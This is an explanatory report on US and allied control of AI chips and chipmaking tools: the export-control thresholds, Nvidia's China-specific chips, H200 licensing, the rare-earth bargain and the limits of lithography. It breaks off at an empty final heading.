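# US control of AI chips, chipmaking tools and a capability lead as a shared premise of Western AI strategy

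## What chokepoint control is and which policies assume it

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few firms or countries that they can deny it to everyone else. The chips that train and run modern AI systems pass through several such stages. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of China, and several American allies also restrict the machines. This practice, called chokepoint control, depends on the assumption ("the premise") that the United States and its allies will keep control of advanced chips and the tools that make them, and will keep a lead in AI capability.

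### From a design file to a data centre

AI chips are processors for the massive parallel arithmetic that AI models require. The leading designer is Nvidia, in California. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research institute Epoch AI, puts Nvidia's share at about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and at over 66% of the computing capacity in use. The other four are Google, Amazon and AMD, all American, and China's Huawei. Designing a chip, the first step in making one, takes a year or longer and produces files that describe its physical layout, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

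Nvidia sends its chip designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds the circuits on thin silicon discs called wafers and cuts them into individual dies. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Most of its plants are in Taiwan. Its first Arizona plant already produces chips of the 4-nanometre generation, and TSMC plans five more plants there as part of a $165 billion investment. A new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, so Taiwan's position will not change quickly.

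TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest circuits. They project patterns onto the wafer using light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Tom's Hardware noted in *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030* that Chinese chipmakers cannot get them.

The processor also needs fast access to data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that sit beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most HBM. CNAS counts more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s, before repeated booms and busts bankrupted one after another. TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a single base, a step called packaging. Nearly every major AI chip is packaged with TSMC's own process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). A shortage of wafers, memory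 or packaging can limit output, so Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks the three separately.

Most of the finished chips go into data centres in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) has ended up there since 2022 and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share is smaller when counted by owner, with Chinese companies holding just over 5% at the end of 2025, against more than 70% for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That count leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity Chinese firms rent abroad, so it understates what they can use.

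The United States has most of the design work and data centres, plus one of the three memory makers. The stages between design and data centres are mainly in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. American officials influence those stages partly by persuasion and partly through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods that foreign firms make with US technology or tools.

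### Why chips are easier to police than data or algorithms

A government could in principle steer AI through any of its inputs: data, algorithms, skilled people or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is the practical one. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Running 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the company's flagship chip of 2022, takes more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. Whoever holds a chip can shut others out, if necessary by unplugging it, and two users cannot use the same computing power at once. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Few firms make them, and new firms cannot easily enter the industry. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, for example, took several decades and billions of dollars to develop.

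A published algorithm, by contrast, is very easy to copy, and the copies remain even if the original is withdrawn. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. The same problem applies to data once someone releases it. Talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties limit how a state may control it.

The case for policing compute has limits. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing, or for whom. Most AI developers rent their chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that many of the machines in its database are available remotely, so their locations are a poor guide to who uses them. Developers who learned to spread training across many smaller sites would be harder to spot. A trained model is a file, and running one copy may take only a few dozen chips. Chip controls can do a good deal to hinder the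 making of a powerful model, but much less to stop it spreading after a theft or public release.

### Weaponized interdependence

The theory of why such positions confer power comes from political science. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argued against a common view that globalisation scatters power. They observed that economic networks concentrate business in a few hubs, because newcomers connect where most others are already connected and large suppliers enjoy economies of scale. Firms build the hubs for efficiency, but a state with legal authority over one can use it to collect the information that flows through (the "panopticon effect") or to cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarised the idea as exploiting a network position "to gain a bargaining advantage over others".

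Farrell and Newman tested the argument on two networks. SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions, served roughly 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its headquarters are near Brussels, and the United States and its allies could both watch the traffic and cut members off, so long as they agreed. On the internet, American agencies could eavesdrop without anyone's consent because so much traffic crosses American territory, but they had no legal means of making American companies shut other countries out. To control a chokepoint, a state therefore needs jurisdiction over the hub, institutions able to use that jurisdiction, and partners if the hub is abroad. Some markets have no hub to control; the oil market, for example, has too many sellers.

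Chips appear only in passing in the article, but they fit its argument well. The hubs are few and slow to replicate, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the power to act through export controls. Because the key factories and tools are foreign, the closer parallel is SWIFT.

A state that uses a network hub as a weapon gives its targets a reason to leave the network. When Washington moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from global supply chains, the Chinese government appears to have begun a major rethink of its reliance on foreign chipmakers. Farrell and Newman argue that states stay in a network only while they gain more from it than they lose. Like Drezner, they think rapid change is most likely to come from US allies defecting, because allies control other hubs or could credibly build their own.

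There is still disagreement about how much of China's drive to make its own chips is a response to American pressure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* records the worry that controls speed China towards independence, which grew after a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip turned up in Huawei phones in 2023. It also records the reply that China was pursuing independence long before the controls of October 2022. Both can be true, since the controls may have added urgency and captive customers to an existing aim. An older disagreement is about how long chokepoints last. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected lopsided networks to even out as others filled the gaps, while Farrell and Newman hold that hubs resist challenge in the short to medium term but concede that they may give way later. The length of that medium term matters for chip controls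 because they are meant to gain time.

### Three claims and two conditions

The premise contains three claims, and each can fail without the others:

- (a) China cannot get enough advanced chips.
- (b) China cannot make them at scale, because the allies withhold the tools.
- (c) The United States keeps a usable lead in capability.

The word "enough" in the first claim is ambiguous. Most AI compute goes into running models for users, and a single training run takes a far smaller share. A chip shortage might not stop a Chinese company from training a strong model but could still limit how many people and firms could use it. Two people who agree on how many chips China has may therefore disagree about whether the policy works, if one thinks the controls are meant to prevent the model from existing and the other thinks they are meant to limit its deployment. Smuggling also directly affects this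 claim, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved chips equal to about a third of China's total compute into the country by the end of 2025.

The claim about manufacturing looks firmer for now, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main doubt is whether Chinese factories can use older lithography machines instead of EUV, which some analysts think is possible with a significant loss of efficiency.

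The capability lead is the time by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. Chips help sustain it, but it could shrink even if both hardware claims held, because methods spread more easily than hardware. The lead must also be usable. A lead of a few weeks would be of little help to a government that needed six months to patch its infrastructure.

The claims depend on two conditions. The first is American political will. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, and that BIS opened such sales to case-by-case review the following month. The change came from a decision in Washington, not from any loosening of the supply chain. The second condition is allied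 consent. Tom's Hardware attributes the fall in sales of chipmaking tools to China in 2025 to Dutch as well as American rules, and a Dutch government can change the Dutch rules.

### The policies, and how to test what they assume

Four kinds of Western policy rely on this premise. Export controls ban sales of powerful AI chips to China or require a licence for them. Allied limits on chipmaking tools aim to stop Chinese factories from making equivalent chips. Cloud oversight uses the companies that rent out chips to identify customers and report very large uses. Other strategies count on a capability lead to provide time for safety research, defence or bargaining from strength.

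Cloud oversight needs its own rules because a user can rent a chip without possessing it. Epoch AI noted in its study of smuggling that, in April 2026, US controls still generally allowed Chinese customers to use chips in data centres outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. The US rule on such remote access came only in November.

Two terms from assumption-based planning, a method of testing what a plan takes for granted, help in judging how much each policy instrument assumes. A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would force a significant change of plan. A signpost is an observable event or measurement that shows an assumption becoming more or less likely to hold. The limits on chipmaking tools rest on the load-bearing assumption that China cannot make AI chips in quantity, and Huawei's yearly output is an obvious signpost.

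Reading that signpost requires a common unit, because a Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip do different amounts of work. The usual one is the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for an Nvidia H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) rates the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, at 1,500 to 1,600 trillion such operations per second. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion, so one 910C counts as roughly 0.77 of an H100. The documentation's best estimate for 2025 is about 600,000 chips, which comes to about 460,000 H100-equivalents.

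The conversion to H100-equivalents is more reliable than the chip count in that calculation. Outside estimates of how many 910Cs Huawei made in 2025 ran from about 300,000 to 653,000, and halving the count halves the result. H100-equivalents are based on specifications on paper and ignore memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute grew 2.6-fold, so a total in H100-equivalents can understate what newer chips add. US rules use a different measure, total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the bit length of the operation and usually ranks chips in much the same order.

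Any such figure also needs a date, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, a shipment equal to a tenth of one quarter's world sales would equal only a fortieth of quarterly world sales eighteen months later.

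## Chip export controls: what they restrict and how often they have changed

American export law sorts goods into numbered categories, and the most powerful AI chips belong to category 3A090. The main test is total processing performance (TPP). A company that wants to ship a 3A090 chip to China must apply to BIS for a licence. BIS's published review policy sets either a presumption of denial, under which it refuses almost every application, or case-by-case review. The government can therefore loosen the controls by changing the review policy without changing the technical thresholds, and it has done so several times since 2025.

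### The thresholds

An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length, so the H100 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It performs twice as many 8-bit operations, which gives the same score, so a designer gains nothing by quoting 8-bit performance instead. The main threshold is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score.

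A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around. A designer could split the H100 into four equal chips, each with a TPP of about 3,950. Each would pass, and a customer could wire the four together to recover most of the original's power. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS blocked this workaround in October 2023 by adding a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The quarter-sized chips would have the same density, because splitting a chip reduces its TPP and area in proportion.

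Export Compliance Daily reported the resulting limits:

- Category 3A090.a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its density is at least 5.92.
- Category 3A090.b covers less powerful chips: those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density between 3.2 and 5.92.

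BIS exempts a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker does not design or market it for data centres, which keeps most gaming cards outside the controls.

### How the rules reach chips made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and other firms often build them into servers elsewhere in Asia. A chip can reach a Chinese customer without entering the United States, so a law that covered only goods shipped from the United States would not apply to it.

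The foreign direct product rule closes that gap. A foreign-made item falls under US export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory that made it relies on equipment that is itself such a product. The rule dates from 1959. BIS applied it to Huawei in 2020 and to advanced chips bound for China in October 2022. TSMC's plants use American etching, deposition and inspection machines, and chip designers use American design software, so practically every leading-edge chip qualifies. A distributor in Singapore needs an American licence to send an H100 to Shanghai, just as an exporter in California would. A Chinese factory that used no American tools would be outside the rule.

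Chinese firms could also try to have a foreign factory make chips they design. Since January 2025, factories that make advanced logic chips for other companies have had to presume that such a chip falls under 3A090.a, unless its designer has approved status or the factory can rebut the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a November 2026 rule, mainly about remote access, narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption.

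### Chips designed to fit the rules

BIS justified the October 2022 controls on military grounds, stating in the Federal Register (2022) that China was using advanced computing to make military decisions faster and more accurate. They restricted a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded in March 2023 with the H800, which had the H100's full processing power but a slower data link, and Chinese companies could buy it without a licence for about seven months. The National Law Review explained that BIS dropped the link speed test in October 2023, after which the H800 also needed a licence.

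Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which 3A090.b begins for chips of moderate density. Its processor is as large as the H100's, which brings its density down to about 2.9. That is below the 3.2 that would have caught it at a lower TPP. Nvidia removed about 85% of the processing power and kept the fast memory, as the specifications show:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
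|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can read from its memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. It does little arithmetic on each parameter, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. The H20's memory bandwidth therefore made it good for running large models, though it was poor for training them. With few users at a time, it could keep up with an H100. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026), a Hudson Institute fellow who favours strict controls, described the H20 as useful for large-scale deployment because of its memory bandwidth.

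The H20 therefore complied with every limit in the controls but undermined one of their purposes. The controls may have been meant to stop China from training frontier models, or to limit how widely Chinese companies could deploy models. The October 2023 limits did much to achieve the first aim, but they left out memory bandwidth, the specification that mattered most for the second. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that the H20 needed a licence, without changing the published thresholds. It reversed that decision in July.

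### Twelve changes in four years

The main changes to the controls were these:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on AI chips for China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Link-speed test dropped, density added, Chinese-owned firms abroad included | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing worldwide | Tighter |
| April 2025 | H20 sales blocked | Tighter |
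| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule covers subsidiaries of blacklisted firms | Tighter |
| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | H200 and similar chips move to case-by-case review | Looser |
| May 2026 | BIS restates the licence requirement for Chinese-owned firms abroad | Tighter |
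| Early November 2026 | Affiliates Rule suspension extended | Looser |
| Mid-November 2026 | Rule on remote access, with licences for five more countries | Tighter |

Policy changed direction four times between April 2025 and May 2026 alone. Officials can move this fast because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue a final rule without advance notice or public comment. This speed can also lead to drafting errors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) corrected "inadvertent errors" in the agency's rules of the previous October.

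The AI Diffusion Rule was the most ambitious of these changes, and exporters never had to comply with most of it. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised its design. Companies would have needed authorisation to send advanced chips to many more countries. BIS would have presumed approval until a country had received a set quantity of chips, and refused applications after that. Eighteen allies and partners were exempt, and trusted operators could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres abroad. The rule also covered the weights (trained parameters) of closed models that took 10^26 or more operations to train. It excluded models whose weights were widely available, and closed models weaker than the best of these.

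Most of the Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025. That month BIS announced that it would not enforce them, but it did not formally replace the rule. Since November 2023 exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer was. The Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement into its own worldwide licensing section, so a year after the announcement exporters asked whether BIS was still enforcing it.

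On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the licence requirement still applied, because it was older than the Diffusion Rule and so had survived the decision not to enforce that rule. Feith argued that the handling of the rule had opened a loophole, and that subsidiaries of Chinese companies in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere had apparently used it for months to obtain Blackwells, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200. If BIS is right about the law, any such unlicensed sales were illegal. The guidance nevertheless allowed data centre operators who were otherwise obeying the rules to keep using the chips they had until further notice.

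### The conditions on H200 sales

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned President Trump's December announcement about the H200 into a licensing policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) makes a chip for China or Macau eligible for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. AMD's MI325X, which BIS names as an example alongside the H200, falls just under both limits, while the Blackwell B200 is too powerful to qualify.

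An applicant must certify several further points:

- American customers will not wait longer for any advanced chip because of the export, and the order will not use factory capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- Exports of the product to China and Macau will total no more than 50% of what American customers have received for use in the United States.
- The buyer has no military or weapons purpose, and will screen its own customers so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.
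- An independent American laboratory will test a sample of each shipment, in the United States, to confirm its performance.

BIS calculates the 50% cap separately for each product, in total processing performance (TPP), counting from the product's first shipment to American customers. If American customers had received two million H200s, Nvidia could send up to one million to China. A chip that needed a licence and was sold only in China would have a cap of zero, so the rule discourages more China-only designs. It does little to limit China's total when a product sells well in the United States.

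The conditions on performance are easier to enforce than the conditions on use. A laboratory can measure a chip's performance before export, but BIS relies on the exporter to collect descriptions of screening and physical security from the Chinese customer, and checks inside China need Chinese cooperation.

The policy also applies only to exports from the United States, though TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. A shipment directly from Taiwan to China still faces presumed denial, as does an H200 for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. To qualify, the chips must first enter the United States, where Nvidia pays a 25% tariff on them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government taxes the chips as imports.

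### What China bought

Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but deliveries were slow. Feith noted in June that China had received none as of April. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that very few had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which put H200 sales to China at under 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data centre revenue.

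By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. A Reuters story on AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), cited a July report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. Chinese officials were prepared to let companies buy H200s for training but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for running models.

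The same Reuters story reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld permission for large imports. Since US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, chips shipped there legally have already cleared US export controls. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so the stockpile equals about 600,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's 2025 output of its main AI chip was about 460,000 by Epoch AI's best estimate. If the figure is right, Beijing could add more computing power by approving the imports than Huawei made that year.

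Nvidia's sales give reason to doubt the reported number of chips in Hong Kong. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, that is 60,000 to 96,000 H200s, and the previous quarter's sales could have added at most about 36,000. The other chips may be stock that Nvidia has not yet booked as sold, or the two anonymous sources behind the number may have overstated it.

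On 17 November, Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia during Jensen Huang's brief absence as chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

Chinese demand for American hardware persists. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial mainland market by the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. As with the H20, the largest legal trade is in products just inside the limits, and a count of H200 licences would not include it.

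### Trade bargaining and rare earths

This control depends as much on American political will as on the thresholds, and the Affiliates Rule shows how foreign pressure affects that will. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American goods, and it usually refuses to grant one. A listed company could avoid the restriction by buying through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 ended this by automatically extending the restrictions to any firm at least 50% owned by listed companies.

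China answered nine days later with controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for motors, weapons and chipmaking machines. China refines most of the world's supply, which gave it a chokepoint that the United States did not hold. Its commerce ministry borrowed the American method of controlling foreign companies' exports. Those companies would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the goods' value. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. Afterwards China suspended its October controls and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule, each for a year.

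The suspension notice in the Federal Register (2025) does not mention the bargain. It provided for the rule to return automatically on 10 November 2026. A few days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed the return until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). BIS expected the first suspension to spare exporters only 245 licence applications. That figure is a poor guide to the rule's effect, since many suppliers would stop selling to an affected firm rather than apply for a licence they expected BIS to refuse.

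Trump's H200 decision also followed the trade negotiations with China, so by early 2026 he had made concessions on two controls while trying to settle a dispute over tariffs and minerals. Farrell and Newman expected states to respond to a chokepoint by building a way around it. China instead used a chokepoint of its own, which took weeks and did not change the chip supply chain. The United States may not be able to keep using its strong position in chips while China can stop factories that need magnets.

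Domestic politics has lately pushed toward tighter controls. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, senators of both parties accused Nvidia of putting sales ahead of security. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. BIS issued the November rule on remote access, but Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of it. Feith supports bills that would take some discretion away from the executive. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would make the Commerce Department notify Congress before it approved sensitive licences. It would also put limits on chip exports into law, which a president could not trade away as easily as a BIS rule.

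### Selling or denying

Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, is the best-known advocate of selling AI chips to China. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), submitted for the December hearing, he argued that America gains when the world builds its AI on American technology, provided that American customers come first. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that he had earlier told an interviewer it would be a disservice to the country "to concede that market". Sales create dependence because developers write their programs for Nvidia's software and would have to rewrite and retest them to move to Huawei's chips. The more Chinese companies build on Nvidia, the more they lose by leaving and the more Washington can threaten to take away. Sales also pay for research.

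Feith replies that chips are only one layer of the industry, and that a Chinese company that buys Nvidia chips can train better models, run a stronger cloud business and then compete with American firms in third countries. The events of 2026 also weaken Huang's argument, because China will become dependent on American chips only if it is willing to buy them. Beijing rationed the H200 and steered companies towards domestic chips for running models, so it will probably not let reliance on Nvidia grow to the point where Washington could exploit it. The RTX Pro orders are the best evidence for Huang's side, since they show that Chinese companies still want to buy American hardware in quantity when their government allows it.

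The revenue argument will strengthen if supply catches up with demand. The $2.4 billion of sales to China was about 2% of the $107.6 billion of data centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the same quarter. China's share is small partly because of the controls, and the RTX Pro orders alone are worth about a third of a quarter's data centre revenue. But while memory and factory capacity are scarce, Nvidia can find buyers elsewhere for most of what it does not sell in China.

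The case for denying China chips begins with the gap in quantity. Feith cited an estimate that American companies would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s (a recent Nvidia chip) in 2026, while Huawei would produce between 62,000 and 160,000. Feith also said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. With domestic supply that small, every imported H200 matters, and Chinese AI executives say the chip shortage is their main constraint.

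Critics of denying China chips reply that it gives Huawei customers it could not otherwise win. Feith answered that Beijing pursued self-reliance in solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls. Another objection is that denial is much less effective at keeping AI out of Chinese weapons planning, the reason BIS gave in 2022, than at keeping China's commercial AI industry short of computing power. A military user needs far fewer chips than a consumer AI business, and smugglers or a few legal purchases can supply them.

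The disagreement is therefore partly about what the controls are for. If the goal is to limit China's total computing power, a cap at half of American purchases is generous, and the H20 and the RTX Pro matter as much as the H200. Selling H200s does little to undermine the controls if they are only meant to keep the newest generation of chips out of China.

Both policies also work only if Washington is consistent. Chinese buyers will come to depend on American chips only if they expect to keep getting them, and bans fail if buyers can stock up between them. A Chinese company that saw H20 sales halted in April 2025 and allowed again in July has good reason to order heavily whenever sales are open and to keep buying from Huawei.

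## Restrictions on chipmaking tools and the consent of allies

When the United States blocks sales of Nvidia's chips to China, Chinese buyers turn to Huawei. The chip controls are therefore only as strong as the limits on what Chinese factories can make for Huawei. The main constraint on those factories is lithography scanners, the machines that print circuit patterns on wafers. Dutch and Japanese companies make these scanners, so the United States cannot restrict their sale on its own.

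### Why lithography is the tightest chokepoint

A chip factory builds a circuit in dozens of layers. For each layer it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called resist, projects a pattern onto it, washes part of the resist away and etches the pattern into the material beneath. A simple formula gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

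Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, which in a dense pattern is about the width of one line. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer. k1 covers everything else the factory can improve, such as the resist and the shape of the illumination. In a single exposure, k1 cannot fall below 0.25, and 0.3 is difficult but workable.

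The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They are called immersion machines because a film of water sits between the lens and the wafer, which raises their numerical aperture to 1.35. They can print a half-pitch of 0.3 × 193 / 1.35, or about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines have a numerical aperture of only 0.33, but they use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the same calculation gives about 12 nanometres.

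EUV light is hard to produce and handle. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors instead of lenses. A laser strikes tiny droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, creating a hot plasma that gives off the light. Only ASML sells a complete EUV machine, though Chinese engineers are working on one. ASML depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss for the optics and Trumpf for the lasers. ASML and Japan's Nikon are the only large suppliers of immersion DUV machines.

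### Getting finer lines out of older machines

A factory without EUV can still make lines finer than its scanner can print by building up the pattern in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning. One method is to print every second line, etch it, coat the wafer again and print the lines in between. Another is to print temporary lines, cover them with a thin film and then strip away everything except the film on their sides. Each temporary line leaves two thin walls, which serve as the mask for etching. Repeating the process gives four lines for each one printed.

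| Method | Half-pitch (nanometres) |
|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, one exposure | 43 |
| Immersion DUV, double patterning | 21 |
| Immersion DUV, quadruple patterning | 11 |
| EUV, one exposure | 12 |

TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines in 2018. "7-nanometre" is a generation name and does not refer to a physical dimension of the chip. The finest wires have a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres, which DUV machines can print with double patterning. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has made 7-nanometre-class chips with the same method. The half-pitch falls to about 14 nanometres in the 5-nanometre generation, a version of which TSMC uses for the H100. A factory with only DUV machines needs quadruple patterning to make wires that fine.

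Using DUV machines instead of EUV adds steps, takes longer and ruins more chips. If a design has ten layers that EUV could print in one exposure each, and DUV needs four exposures for each, the wafer makes thirty extra passes through the factory. At a day per pass, a common rule of thumb, that adds a month to production. If each extra pass ruined 1% of the chips, the factory would lose 26% of them in total, because 0.99 to the power of thirty is 0.74. The figures vary between real factories, but losses compound in the same way. Each scanner also handles fewer finished wafers, so the factory has to buy more scanners.

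In multiple patterning, each pass must line up with the one before to within a few nanometres. A scanner with too much misalignment, which engineers call overlay, is much less useful for this, so Dutch and American officials have used overlay to decide which DUV machines to restrict.

### Who supplies the rest of the factory

Multiple patterning moves work from the scanner to etching and deposition machines, and American companies are strongest there.

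| Step | Main suppliers | Home country |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands, Japan |
| Coating and developing resist | Tokyo Electron | Japan |
| Etching | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Depositing thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
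| Inspection and measurement | KLA | United States |
| Resist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka, Shin-Etsu | Japan |

A chip factory needs every type of tool in this table. The United States could therefore stop a Chinese factory's expansion by withholding inspection tools alone, if no other supplier stepped in. Most of the tools have another supplier, usually in Japan or, increasingly, in China. Lithography tools have the fewest alternatives, but their main supplier answers to the Dutch government.

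### The controls since 2019

The Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese factories. It also barred American citizens from supporting those factories, so Lam, Applied Materials and KLA withdrew engineers. ASML and Tokyo Electron could keep selling, so American firms bore the losses while China still got most of the tools.

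The United States spent the following months persuading the Netherlands and Japan to join. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Its rule does not mention China, but it makes exports to about 40 friendly countries and territories much easier than exports to anyone else. In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's newer immersion machines, starting with the NXT:2000i. It left out two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, which chipmakers can also use for multiple patterning. The United States restricted those two for advanced Chinese factories through its own rules that October, and the Netherlands took over the licensing a year later.

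In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 140 entities to its Entity List, most of them Chinese toolmakers and chip factories, and controlled 24 more types of equipment. It also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), setting a threshold that covered every type then in production. The foreign direct product rule extended the memory control to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

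BIS claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment bound for certain Chinese factories, but exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. The exemption was part of a bargain in which the United States would not impose its controls on allies that had adequate controls of their own.

### What still reached China

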